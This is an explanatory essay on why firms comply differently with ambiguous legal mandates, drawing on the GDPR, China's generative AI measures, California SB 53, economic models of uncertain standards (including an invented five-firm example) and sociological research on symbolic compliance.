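# Why Firms Comply Differently with the Same Ambiguous Safety Rules

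## What makes a safety mandate ambiguous, and what counts as complying differently?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and required companies to have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Google relied on its users' consent for personalised advertising, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had just stopped relying on consent and argued that the advertising was a necessary part of its contract with each user, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

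Divergent compliance is the general name for this situation: differences between firms in how strictly, by what method or how openly they carry out the same legal duty. It has most room where the duty is an ambiguous mandate, one whose wording leaves open what conduct satisfies it. Four laws that bind many firms at once make such differences visible:

- The GDPR governs how organisations process the personal data of people in the EU.
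- China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services govern AI services that produce text, images, audio or video for the mainland public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other central regulators in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).
- California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans of their own design and keep to them.
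- The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI across many sectors and places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### Rules, standards and the sources of ambiguity

Legislators can write a duty as a rule or as a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because it fixes the required conduct in advance, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a regulator or court judges the conduct later. One sentence of a law can contain both. California's SB 53, an AI law archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to send the state summaries of certain risk assessments "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The three-month interval is a rule, and the alternative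 is a standard because the developer can propose any reasonable schedule.

Kaplow argued that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, because people have to work out what they mean before acting and an adjudicator has to apply them to past conduct. The state therefore does most of the interpreting once when it writes a rule, whereas each firm has to interpret a standard separately, with its own lawyers, and firms may reach different answers.

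Legislators often use ambiguous wording on purpose. *Regulatory Compliance within the Software Industry* (Kempe, 2024) defines a regulatory ambiguity as a phrase that lacks a clear meaning and so allows several interpretations or none, but does not treat every such phrase as a drafting error. A requirement for "reasonable security standards" can stay in force as technology changes, while a requirement to use a named technique would go out of date. With advanced AI, legislators also use ambiguous wording because they know too little to be specific. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an evidence dilemma in which early action may entrench policies that do not work and delay may leave the public open to serious harm. California attempted to resolve this dilemma with SB 53, which leaves risk practices to developers but requires them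 to disclose evidence. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks.

A mandate can be ambiguous because it leaves a term undefined. In AGORA's English text, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) repeatedly requires "effective measures" to prevent discrimination, make services more accurate and transparent, improve training data, and keep minors from becoming dependent on the service. Article 22 defines three terms, but not "effective measures."

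A mandate can also be ambiguous because it omits a threshold. SB 53 specifies how large a catastrophe must be: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But it does not specify how capable a model must be before the risk of a catastrophe becomes a concern. The statute refers instead to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so each company sets its own.

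When a rule's scope is unclear, a firm may not know whether the duty applies to it at all. Article 17 of the Chinese measures requires security assessments and algorithm filings from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase plausibly covers a chatbot that discusses the news but not a tool that only draws furniture, and a provider somewhere between the two has to decide for itself. California's SB 53 instead uses numerical thresholds of more than 10^26 computing operations in training and, for the heaviest duties, more than $500 million in annual revenue. A clear scope can still be inadequate. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the bill, thought this was a mistake.

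Finally, a firm may understand a rule and still not know what will happen if it ignores it. SB 53 sets a civil penalty "dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Developers can only guess how the Attorney General will grade severity or how often the office will sue. The law professors Alex Raskolnikov and Scott Baker, whose work is the subject of Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why*, separate uncertainty about enforcement from uncertainty about the law itself. American securities law prohibits "material" misstatements and leaves regulators and courts to decide what is material. A company that overstates its earnings by 10 percent may not know whether it has broken the law, but it can reasonably expect regulators to start with a company that overstated by 30 percent.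 Many firms would pay for more clarity. In a survey of business leaders in 35 countries by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for better guidance on an international framework against tax havens, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

### When the firm is also the enforcer

Some mandates cover the conduct of a firm's users as well as its own. Under delegated enforcement, a state makes private firms detect and stop prohibited conduct and punishes the firms that fail. China's measures are a clear example. Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who break the law through the service, with steps ranging from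 warnings to cutting them off. Article 21 lets regulators order a provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s also delegates enforcement, since the platforms have to find and exclude the children.

Under delegation, a firm must judge not only which conduct the state prohibits but also how hard to look for it. The first judgment can be difficult because one category in the Chinese measures, "harming the nation's image", is vague. Incentives also favor blocking, since Article 14 requires providers to act on illegal content but does not require them to leave lawful content alone. A cautious provider may therefore block a good deal of content that no official has ever objected to. Over-compliance means doing more than the law turns out to require, and a firm often cannot tell at the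 time that it is over-complying because nobody has yet settled what the law requires.

### Four ways to differ

Firms differ most obviously in how strictly they comply. For example, one chatbot refuses a question that another answers, or a developer holds back a model while a competitor releases one with similar test results.

Firms can also use different methods without necessarily differing in strictness. When seeking consent, Google put a setting for personalised ads behind a "More options" button, with the box already ticked. Meta required users to click "I accept" on new terms of service or lose access. It is hard to say which approach was stricter.

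Third, firms differ in what they document. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they noted that the major developers had already begun to publish frontier AI frameworks, their plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models, but that "not all developers" reported consistently or fully enough. Two companies might run the same tests, but one might publish forty pages about them and the other a paragraph. A company might also publish a long document but do little safety work. Policies and offices that show attention to a law without much changing what the firm does are called symbolic compliance.

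A firm may also stay out of the market. China's measures do not apply to companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company can avoid the filing duty by keeping its system in-house. Firms that stay out do not appear on lists of those that complied, so comparing only the listed firms understates how differently companies reacted to the law.

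None of these differences is a breach in itself. Two developers with different risk thresholds can both satisfy SB 53, because the law lets each developer choose its own. Google and Meta, however, both failed to comply with privacy law. In January 2019 the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, fined Google €50 million, partly because the consent it collected was neither informed nor specific. In final decisions at the end of 2022, the Irish regulator fined Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram.

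The two companies failed in different ways, though. The CNIL objected only to how Google obtained consent, not to consent as a legal ground, so better screens could have fixed the problem. Meta relied on contract, a legal ground it could not use, but regulators disagreed about that until late in the case. The Data Protection Commission had found in its draft decisions that Meta could in principle rely on contract. Ten of the 47 other authorities objected, the two sides could not reach a consensus, and the European Data Protection Board, which settles such disputes, decided against Meta in December 2022. So for four and a half years it was unsettled whether Meta was in breach. The fines can't be used to rank the two companies, because different regulators set them years apart and both totals also covered failures to inform users properly.

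### Five explanations

Risk appetite is one possible reason two firms comply so differently with the same text. It is the amount of legal and reputational risk a firm will accept in exchange for lower cost or a better product, so two firms may agree on the odds of a fine and still choose differently.

Firms may also disagree about how likely they are to be caught and punished. An enforcement signal is anything that changes a firm's estimate of that likelihood, such as an inspection, new guidance or a fine on another firm. The CNIL's fine on Google, its first under the GDPR's new limits on fines, was presumably an enforcement signal to every company that used pre-ticked consent boxes.

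Technical capacity is the staff, tools and knowledge a firm needs to do what the law requires. A firm that lacks them may fail to comply even when it fully intends to.

Market position covers a firm's size, visibility, competitors and dependence on the regulator's goodwill. Kempe attributes Boeing's wish to avoid a full new certification for its 737 MAX to competition from a fuel-efficient Airbus.

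The remaining explanation is how lawyers, engineers and managers inside the firm interpret a legal phrase and turn it into a working instruction. The video-call company Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption and compliance with American health-privacy law, but it used "end-to-end encryption" to mean something weaker than the industry's definition.

### How researchers measure compliance

To test any of these explanations, a researcher needs to know what firms actually do, which is harder to find out than it sounds.

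Official records such as inspection reports, filings and fines document real decisions about real firms, but they cover only what officials looked for and found. A firm that inspectors visit every month may look worse than a less compliant one that they never visit, and a study of whether inspections improve compliance is circular if its data also come from inspections. Records also lag. A list of GDPR fines drawn up in 2020 would have shown Google in breach over its advertising, but not yet Meta. Sometimes official records also depend on the firm's own judgement. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff certify the 737 MAX, and Boeing rated the plane's new flight-control software as a low risk before two crashes killed 346 people.

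Surveys can cover conduct that no inspector saw, but managers have reasons not to admit violations and may not remember them. Asking the people whom a law is meant to protect avoids that problem. Australia's online safety regulator surveyed more than 4,000 people about the ban on social media for under-16s, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026), and found that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after it took effect. The regulator blamed weak age checks. The overall share of teenagers still using social media is a good measure of whether the ban worked but a poor measure of any one company's effort, because it doesn't show which platform checked badly or how many teenagers got past a serious check.

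Outside testing does not depend on anyone being candid. In September 2018, CNIL staff followed the steps a user takes to create a Google account on a new Android phone and found that some essential information took five or six actions to reach. But a firm may recognise the test. Volkswagen put software in more than 11 million diesel cars that used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect an emissions test. The software switched on the full emission controls only during a test, so the cars passed from 2009 on. The deception began to come to light when a clean-air group's 2013 study compared laboratory results with results on the road. Kempe concludes that regulators who check only a product's output invite manipulation of whatever produces it.

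An easier method is to grade firms' published policies and reports against a checklist. This yields comparable scores for a whole industry, but the scores describe only what firms wrote. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. A checklist would have credited the framework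 with a threshold and a safeguard without showing whether OpenAI had kept to either.

Fieldwork, meaning long observation and interviews inside a firm, gets closest to daily practice. Somebody who waits tables at a restaurant for a year may learn that the owner turns on the smoke purifier only for inspectors. Fieldwork also shows the same business obeying one rule and faking the paperwork for another, or obeying a rule to get its licence and dropping it a month later, which casts doubt on any single compliance score for a firm. But a researcher can watch only two or three businesses this way, and those that agree to it may not be typical.

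## Why might well-informed firms choose different levels of compliance?

Even a complete record of what firms do would not show why they do it. Economists can explain lax compliance without assuming ignorance or bad character. Two firms can read the same law and hire equally good lawyers, yet choose different levels of compliance because strictness costs one of them more or a penalty would hurt it less.

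### Penalties as a price

Becker (1974) proposed in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. Becker meant the argument to cover tax evasion, collusion between companies and white-collar crime as well as burglary.

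The cost of an offence depends on the penalty and the probability of paying it. A 20 percent chance of a $20 million fine costs a firm $4 million on average, and so does a 10 percent chance of a $40 million fine. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average cost, treats the two alike. A risk-averse firm fears the larger fine more, so doubling the fine changes its conduct more than doubling the odds would. People who like risk respond more to the odds. Becker noted that judges generally think certainty of punishment deters criminals better than severity, which would mean that criminals on balance like risk. That doesn't show how companies view risk, but comparing how a firm responds to larger fines and to higher odds can reveal its risk appetite.

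A firm under an ambiguous mandate chooses how far to comply. Bird and Park (2017), in *Turning Corporate Compliance into Competitive Advantage*, describe compliance as a range from severe breach to full conformity, and argue that a firm's place on it can depend on its market position, staff, capital and relations with the regulator. A firm required to take "effective measures" also has to act before anyone tells it what those measures are.

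### How an unclear standard pulls both ways

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what a risk-neutral firm does when it must act before learning the standard. In one of their examples, a railway's trains throw sparks that may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or spending more on spark arresters, but it does not know how much risk a court will accept as reasonable.

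This uncertainty has two opposing effects. A lenient court might not make the railway pay for the fires it causes, which encourages it to take too much risk. But each extra precaution also makes the court less likely to hold the railway liable, and if it isn't liable, it avoids paying for any of the fires, including those that would have happened even with proper care. That encourages it to take too little risk.

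Suppose the railway takes risk x and expects to cause harm L(x), and F(x) is the probability that a court finds x too high. At x*, the level of risk that is best for society, the railway's incentive to take still more risk is

[1 − F(x*)] · L′(x*) − F′(x*) · L(x*)

where the dashes mark how fast each quantity rises with x. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the railway can expect to get away with. The part after it is the extra risk of having to pay the whole bill. If the result is positive, the railway under-complies, and if it is negative, the railway over-complies. Calfee and Craswell measure both against what is best for society, not against what the law turns out to require.

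How far a firm complies depends heavily on the penalty for a slight breach. If a railway that narrowly fails the standard owes damages for every fire, it has good reason to leave a margin. If it owes damages only for the extra fires its breach caused, a narrow failure costs almost nothing, so that reason disappears and uncertainty can only cause under-compliance. Similarly, if California's Attorney General asks for token sums for small breaches of SB 53, AI developers will have little reason to do more than they think the law probably requires.

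Calfee and Craswell also found that even when a court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient, firms can over-comply or under-comply. Under-compliance is most likely where proper care would nearly eliminate the risk, because the expected liability at that level of care is small and firms gain little by avoiding it. Safety rules about rare disasters may fit that description.

Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017) reproduces one of the pair's later simulations and adds the probability that a court would find the firm's choice lawful. In the simulation, the best level of risk is 500, the possible legal standards centre on that level, and every breach is detected. Lower numbers in the middle column mean more care.

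| Spread of possible standards (standard deviation) | Risk the firm chooses | Probability that it is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | 100% |
| 50 | 425 | 93% |
| 100 | 407 | 82% |
| 200 | 429 | 64% |
| 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 626 | 45% |

A little vagueness makes the firm over-comply, and a lot makes it under-comply. Raskolnikov doubts that real laws are ever as vague as the bottom rows assume. At a spread of 400, even a firm that made no effort would have about a 10 percent chance of passing, and few real standards are that lenient. Without those rows, vagueness in this simulation leads only to over-compliance.

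Raskolnikov also questions the benchmark, because nobody knows the socially best amount of legal advice or paperwork. The right-hand column may therefore be more useful, and its values rise steadily as the law becomes clearer. So a firm can make less effort under a clearer law and still be more likely to comply.

### Five firms under one vague rule

An invented example, with numbers that come from no real company, shows how the main explanations fit into this account. A firm chooses how strictly to comply, from x = 0 (no effort) to x = 1 (the most that any regulator could demand). Strictness costs c·x²/2, so each step costs more than the one before. The regulator's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, which means that a firm at x falls short with probability 1 − x. If it falls short, it has a probability p of getting caught and then loses D. Its total expected cost is

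c·x²/2 + p·D·(1 − x)

At strictness x, a small increase in strictness costs c·x per unit and saves p·D per unit. The firm does best where the two are equal, at x = p·D/c. With c = 10, p = 0.2 and D = 20, and money in millions of dollars, it chooses x = 0.4.

Four other firms each differ from this ordinary firm in one way. The cautious firm is more averse to risk and counts every dollar of penalty as two. The alarmed firm has seen a competitor pay a fine and estimates p at 0.4. The capable firm has better engineers, so its c is 5. The exposed firm would lose customers worth another 20 if the regulator caught it.

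| Firm | What differs | Strictness | Spending on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cautious | risk appetite | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Alarmed | enforcement signal | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Capable | technical capacity | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Exposed | market position | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Anyone who observed only how strict these firms were would see one lax firm and four identical strict ones. They couldn't tell whether fear, news, skill or customers had led a strict firm to 0.8, because p, D and c affect the choice only through p·D/c. A combination of differences can also lead to 0.8, as it does for a firm with p = 0.3 and c = 7.5. So a study that finds that larger companies comply more strictly has not yet shown why, since larger companies may have more engineers, more to lose and more contact with the regulator.

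Now suppose the regulator publishes guidance that places the threshold somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with the average still at 0.5. Inside that band, each step of strictness reduces the risk of falling short five times as fast as before, and going above 0.6 brings no further benefit. For the ordinary firm, a small increase in strictness inside the band saves at a rate of 20 and costs at a rate of at most 6, so it raises its strictness to 0.6. The other four firms lower theirs to 0.6.

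The firms still differ in caution, information, skill and exposure, but the clearer rule hides these differences. A researcher who studied only firms under precise rules could easily conclude that such differences have no effect. Raskolnikov describes the same convergence, in which firms that had chosen 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60 all move to just above 0.5 once the law draws a clear line there. In the invented example, every firm also becomes more likely to comply. The four strict firms had an 80 percent chance of meeting the threshold at 0.8 and are certain to meet it at 0.6.

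Firms converge only if the penalty is worth avoiding. Reaching 0.6 costs the ordinary firm 1.8. A firm that puts its chance of getting caught at 5 percent expects to lose only 1 by doing nothing, so it does nothing under the clear rule, though it would have made a small effort of 0.1 under the vague one. In Raskolnikov's own model, firms similarly evade the law once the probability of detection falls below roughly 10 percent.

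### When regulators pursue the worst offenders

The regulator in this example treats a near miss and a flagrant breach alike. Real regulators with limited staff tend to pursue flagrant breaches, a practice called targeted enforcement. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, modelled it with an American livestock farm that wants to avoid designation as a "significant contributor of pollutants". The farm decides what share of its waste to capture in a lagoon, and the probability of enforcement equals how far that share falls short of the share the regulator later requires. A farm that captured 40 percent faces a 10 percent chance of enforcement if the regulator requires 50 percent, and a 50 percent chance if it requires 90 percent.

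Under targeted enforcement, vague law harms even a risk-neutral firm. Greater vagueness makes the firm more likely to fall far short of the standard or far exceed it. Falling far short raises the chance of punishment, but far exceeding the standard brings no extra benefit. Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why so many businesses would accept higher taxes in return for clearer ones, without assuming that large multinationals are risk-averse.

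Targeting also changes what the five invented firms do. If a firm's chance of a penalty is p multiplied by the size of its shortfall, the ordinary firm chooses about 0.29 and the four strict firms choose 0.44. All five are laxer than before because the regulator now lets many small shortfalls go. The gap between the ordinary firm and the strict firms shrinks from 0.4 to 0.16, and the four strict firms are still impossible to tell apart.

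Vagueness has the opposite effect when a firm needs permission before it acts and the regulator approves only clear cases. A rejected firm loses the same amount whether its plan fell slightly or far short, but a firm gains if the regulator reads the law leniently. Vaguer law makes very lenient readings more likely, so the firm benefits from it. A filing regime in which officials review a service before launch is close to this situation.

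### Objections to the model

One objection is that firms seldom know p, because regulators rarely publish the odds of an inspection and a new law has no enforcement record. Baker and Raskolnikov partly answer this by pointing out that a risk-neutral firm needs only an average. A firm that thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 behaves just as if it were 0.2. In Columbia Law School's account of their work, variation in the rate of inspections has no bearing on compliance, but this is true only while the average stays the same. A higher average would make firms stricter. Their answer doesn't help when firms' best guesses are far apart, since two careful firms could guess 0.1 and 0.4 from the same thin evidence, and much of the difference in their compliance would then come from those guesses.

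Another objection is that a firm's decisions are made by people whose interests may differ from the firm's. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may have left by the time any fine arrives. If that manager counts penalties at half their value, the ordinary firm ends up at 0.2. A compliance officer who expects to lose their job after a scandal may push for 0.8. Economists call the resulting losses to the owners an agency cost, and Baker and Raskolnikov accept that managers' personal caution can make a firm act as if it were risk-averse. The model can account for this by using the decision-maker's stakes. But a researcher then has to find out who made the decision, and one company may be strict about one product and lax about another. Inferring the manager's caution from the firm's conduct and then using it to explain that conduct would also be circular.

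Capped fines are a more serious difficulty. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the revenue of the developers that have the heaviest duties under it. With D = 1, the ordinary firm chooses a compliance level of 0.02, which is close to ignoring the law. But fines for multiple violations can add up, and a firm seldom loses only the fine. Customers may leave, and China's regulators can order a provider to suspend its service. With the fine capped at 1 and the same 20 of business at risk, the exposed firm would still choose 0.42. Low caps therefore make compliance depend mostly on market position, and a firm with few customers to lose has little reason to comply.

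The model also omits firms that exit the market. Under the vague rule, the ordinary firm's compliance spending and expected penalties total 3.2, so it would not offer a product that earned less than that. Under the clearer rule they total 1.8, so products that earn between 1.8 and 3.2 become worthwhile.

Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, showed that heavier penalties can reduce the number of firms that comply. In their example, the regulator misjudges one case in four, and some firms gain much more than others from taking part in the regulated activity. Doubling the penalty raises compliance among high-gain firms from half to all. But only a quarter of the low-gain firms had been taking part, all of them compliant, and the heavier penalty drives them out because even a compliant firm now expects to lose too much to mistaken penalties. If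 more than two-thirds of firms are low-gain, fewer firms comply in total, even though a count of violations would show an improvement.

### Telling the explanations apart

If we cannot tell why firms differ from their strictness alone, we may be able to tell from how they respond when the rules or their circumstances change. The next table shows how strict each invented firm would be after each of four separate changes to the original vague rule.

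| Firm | Half the odds of a fine, double the fine | Regulator publishes the true odds (0.2) | Free tools bring c down to 5 for all | No fine, but the regulator still names offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cautious | above 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Alarmed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Capable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

If risk appetite is the cause, a firm should respond more to the size of a penalty than to its likelihood, as in Becker's comparison. When fines become half as likely but larger, only the cautious firm becomes stricter. (Counting each dollar twice was a simplification. A truly risk-averse firm gives a large loss more than proportional weight.) The exposed firm relaxes, because it is half as likely to lose customers and has no more of them at stake. Risk appetite should also show up in unrelated areas, such as tax planning,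 and might change when new owners take over.

Enforcement signals should change firms' behavior by giving them new information. When the regulator publishes the true odds, only the alarmed firm changes, and it becomes less strict because it had overestimated them. More generally, firms should adjust their compliance soon after an inspection or a fine on a competitor, and firms with the same information should become more alike. A firm that was already well informed should hardly react.

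Differences in technical capacity are visible in firms' accounts. The capable firm reaches 0.8 for half of what the other strict firms spend, and it is the only firm that free tools leave unchanged. A gap caused by capacity should also appear only in duties that need the scarce skill. A firm without machine-learning engineers may filter harmful content badly, but it can publish a contact address as easily as any other firm.

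Under the market-position explanation, a firm would stay fairly strict even without fines, as long as customers or officials could see what it did. It should be strictest where its conduct is most visible, and losing customers to a rival after a scandal should affect it more than an increase in the maximum fine set by law.

The fifth explanation, interpretation, requires changing the model, because all five firms have the same beliefs about where the threshold might lie. Suppose two firms have the ordinary firm's costs, odds and penalties but different lawyers. If one firm's lawyers are sure that the threshold lies in the lower half of the range, that firm chooses 0.5, which it believes is safe. If the other's are sure that it lies in the upper half, that firm makes no effort, despite its stricter reading of the law. Its best attempt to comply would cost 4.8, counting the remaining risk,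 while doing nothing costs 4.

Interpretations can also change without any change in the law. Raskolnikov, drawing on experience in legal practice, describes how lawyers first advise that transferring 80 percent of a company's assets should count as transferring "substantially all" of them. When no regulator objects, they treat 80 percent as safe and begin to approve lower percentages. If interpretation affects compliance independently of costs, information and exposure, firms that are alike in all three should still differ, and the differences should follow the advisers they use. Firms should also differ in their methods, which a scale from 0 to 1 cannot capture. For example, Google relied on consent and Meta on contract.

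## How do firms decide what an unclear law means?

In the economic model, the meaning of an unclear law is a fact that firms have yet to learn. Organisational sociologists argue that firms also help create that meaning, because judges and regulators get their idea of compliance partly from what firms already do. A policy a company adopts today may become the standard a court uses to judge its competitors ten years later.

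### From company policy to legal standard

The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it does not clearly define discrimination. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers interpreted the law. *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast episode about her work by Talking About Organizations, describes a 1992 article in which she named three features of a law that leave organisations to work out compliance for themselves: ambiguous terms, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement.

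In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) developed this into a theory called legal endogeneity. "Endogenous" means coming from within. According to the theory, employment law got part of its content from the employers it was supposed to control.

Employers first respond to an unclear law by creating visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. The statutes do not explicitly require any of these. But a company can easily produce a written policy, while it would struggle to prove that hundreds of separate hiring decisions were fair.

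Professionals then spread compliance structures from firm to firm. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) describe employment lawyers who reassure clients that these structures can protect them from liability. If a grievance procedure survives a lawsuit, or never attracts one, other employers copy it.

Managers also translate the law into their own language, a process Edelman calls managerialization. They turn a ban on race and sex discrimination into a diversity programme that may count differences in dress style as diversity, and a complaint about racism into a personality conflict.

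Employees may also accept their employer's interpretation of the law. Someone who sees a formal complaints procedure may assume that the employer obeys the law, or that a lawsuit would be too hard to win. If an employee does sue, the employer's lawyers present the procedure to the judge as evidence of fairness.

In the last step, judges accept that evidence. Most federal judges have held senior posts in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, so they are used to seeing such procedures as signs of good management. Their opinions then give lawyers a better reason to recommend the same procedures to the next client.

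Symbolic compliance can therefore develop without anyone planning to evade the law. Employers follow professional advice, advisers recommend procedures that courts have accepted, and courts accept the procedures that respectable employers use, all without having to check whether those procedures reduce discrimination.

### How judges treated the structures

Researchers can test the last step because judges publish their reasons. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how each opinion treated 45 kinds of structure. They recorded deference when a judge used a structure as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the structure was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate.

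In 1984, an appeal court overturned an employee's victory in a race-discrimination suit against a hospital, noting that he had not used its grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". In a 1986 case, by contrast, a power company said that its anti-nepotism policy prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court examined the policy, found that the company had ignored it for many men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman. The researchers did not count that ruling as deference.

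Courts' deference became more common. In the district courts, which hear cases first, it appeared in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

Krieger and colleagues then used the same sample to see who won. With other features of the case held constant, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, which would lower an even chance to about 25 percent. A structure that the judge examined and found adequate would lower the same chance to about 23 percent, so an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much as an approved one. Judges also deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

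Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't prove that deference caused the losses. A judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards. They give two reasons to doubt that this fully explains the pattern. It was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in a subset of cases where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee, so a judge who knowingly did so would risk reversal. But neither check rules out the simpler possibility that judges look less closely at an employer's policies when the employee's other evidence is weak.

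The opinions support the claim that courts reward firms simply for having these structures, but they can't show whether the structures changed how firms treated their employees.

### The people who do the interpreting

Lawyers, compliance staff, engineers and production managers in a company each read part of a law, and they may disagree about what it means. *Justifying Non-Compliance* (Corneliussen, 2004) cites a study of major corporate scandals in which some breaches arose because the production department understood the law differently from the company's lawyers. Safety engineers sometimes lacked the authority to make others listen.

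Compliance officers can have the same problem. Krieger and colleagues cite research on employers who created equal-opportunity offices but gave them no real power to change decisions. Two firms with identical offices may behave quite differently, depending on whether managers can ignore the office's recommendations.

In software companies, a developer may decide what a legal phrase means. Kempe interviewed and surveyed people in the industry, then observed practitioners as they interpreted ambiguous regulations. The dissertation proposes a method called ambiguity modelling, in which developers record each ambiguity, such as an unclear term or two conflicting requirements, and can ask for guidance on it. The record lets an auditor see which reading the team chose. But it shows only that the developers thought about the requirement, and an auditor who accepted it without checking the software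 would repeat the judges' mistake.

The people who interpret a law may also have reasons to prefer a particular answer. Langevoort points out in *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance* that firms vary considerably in how they interpret regulators' commands and signals, and that this makes enforcement harder. A manager taking a calculated risk knows that a lenient reading may be wrong and weighs the possible fine against the savings. A self-deceived manager sincerely believes the lenient reading, so a larger fine has little effect because they do not expect to pay it. A letter from the regulator rejecting that reading might work better.

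It can be very hard to tell real uncertainty about a rule from an excuse for breaking it, as a case from Norway shows. A small biotech company grew genetically modified bacteria. Its licence required it to kill the bacteria before releasing any waste and to report "all accidents and unforeseen events" to the Institute of Public Health. When the company applied to renew the licence, the institute asked for its test results. They showed that at least eight of that year's 142 releases had accidentally contained bacteria that were not fully inactivated, and that in five releases genes for antibiotic resistance had not been properly broken up. The company had not reported them, and blamed "an uncertainty over when the Institute should be informed".

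The word "all" seems to leave little room for uncertainty, although a company might wonder whether an imperfect batch counts as an accident. The company's reading also let it avoid some awkward letters. But it handed over the damaging results within days of the request, which a company determined to hide them probably wouldn't have done. Corneliussen considers several explanations, including inattention, lack of knowledge, disagreement with the rule, a sincere view of what was adequate, and a calculation of risks, and concludes that the evidence doesn't single out any of them. Corneliussen had access to the ministry's file and interviews with both sides, so a regulator with only the company's letter would know less.

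### Management style at fourteen pulp mills

Firms may also differ because of lasting habits. The most detailed evidence comes from *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003), a study of 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, and the American states of Washington and Georgia. The researchers chose mills with comparable technology and reputations ranging from excellent to poor. They interviewed managers at every mill and collected data on water pollution for 1998 and 1999.

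Before analysing the pollution data, the researchers classified each mill by its management style. They looked at how actively managers sought environmental information, how they responded to regulators and neighbours, and how far they had built environmental care into daily work. This produced five types:

- Environmental Laggards comply only to avoid costly enforcement.
- Reluctant Compliers aim for the legal minimum, read their permits narrowly and tolerate occasional breaches.
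- Committed Compliers take the law seriously and usually leave a margin of safety.
- Environmental Strategists often go further than the law requires because they expect it to pay in the long run.
- True Believers go further still, partly because they think it is right.

None of the mills was a true Laggard. The table shows average organic pollution in the wastewater of the 12 mills with data, and reported chemical spills at seven American mills.

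| Management style | Mills with pollution data | Organic pollution (kg a day) | Spills per mill per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Believer | 3 | 1,288 | 0 |
| Environmental Strategist | 4 | 2,304 | 1.5 |
| Committed Complier | 4 | 3,607 | 3.5 |
| Reluctant Complier | 1 | 4,726 | 3 |

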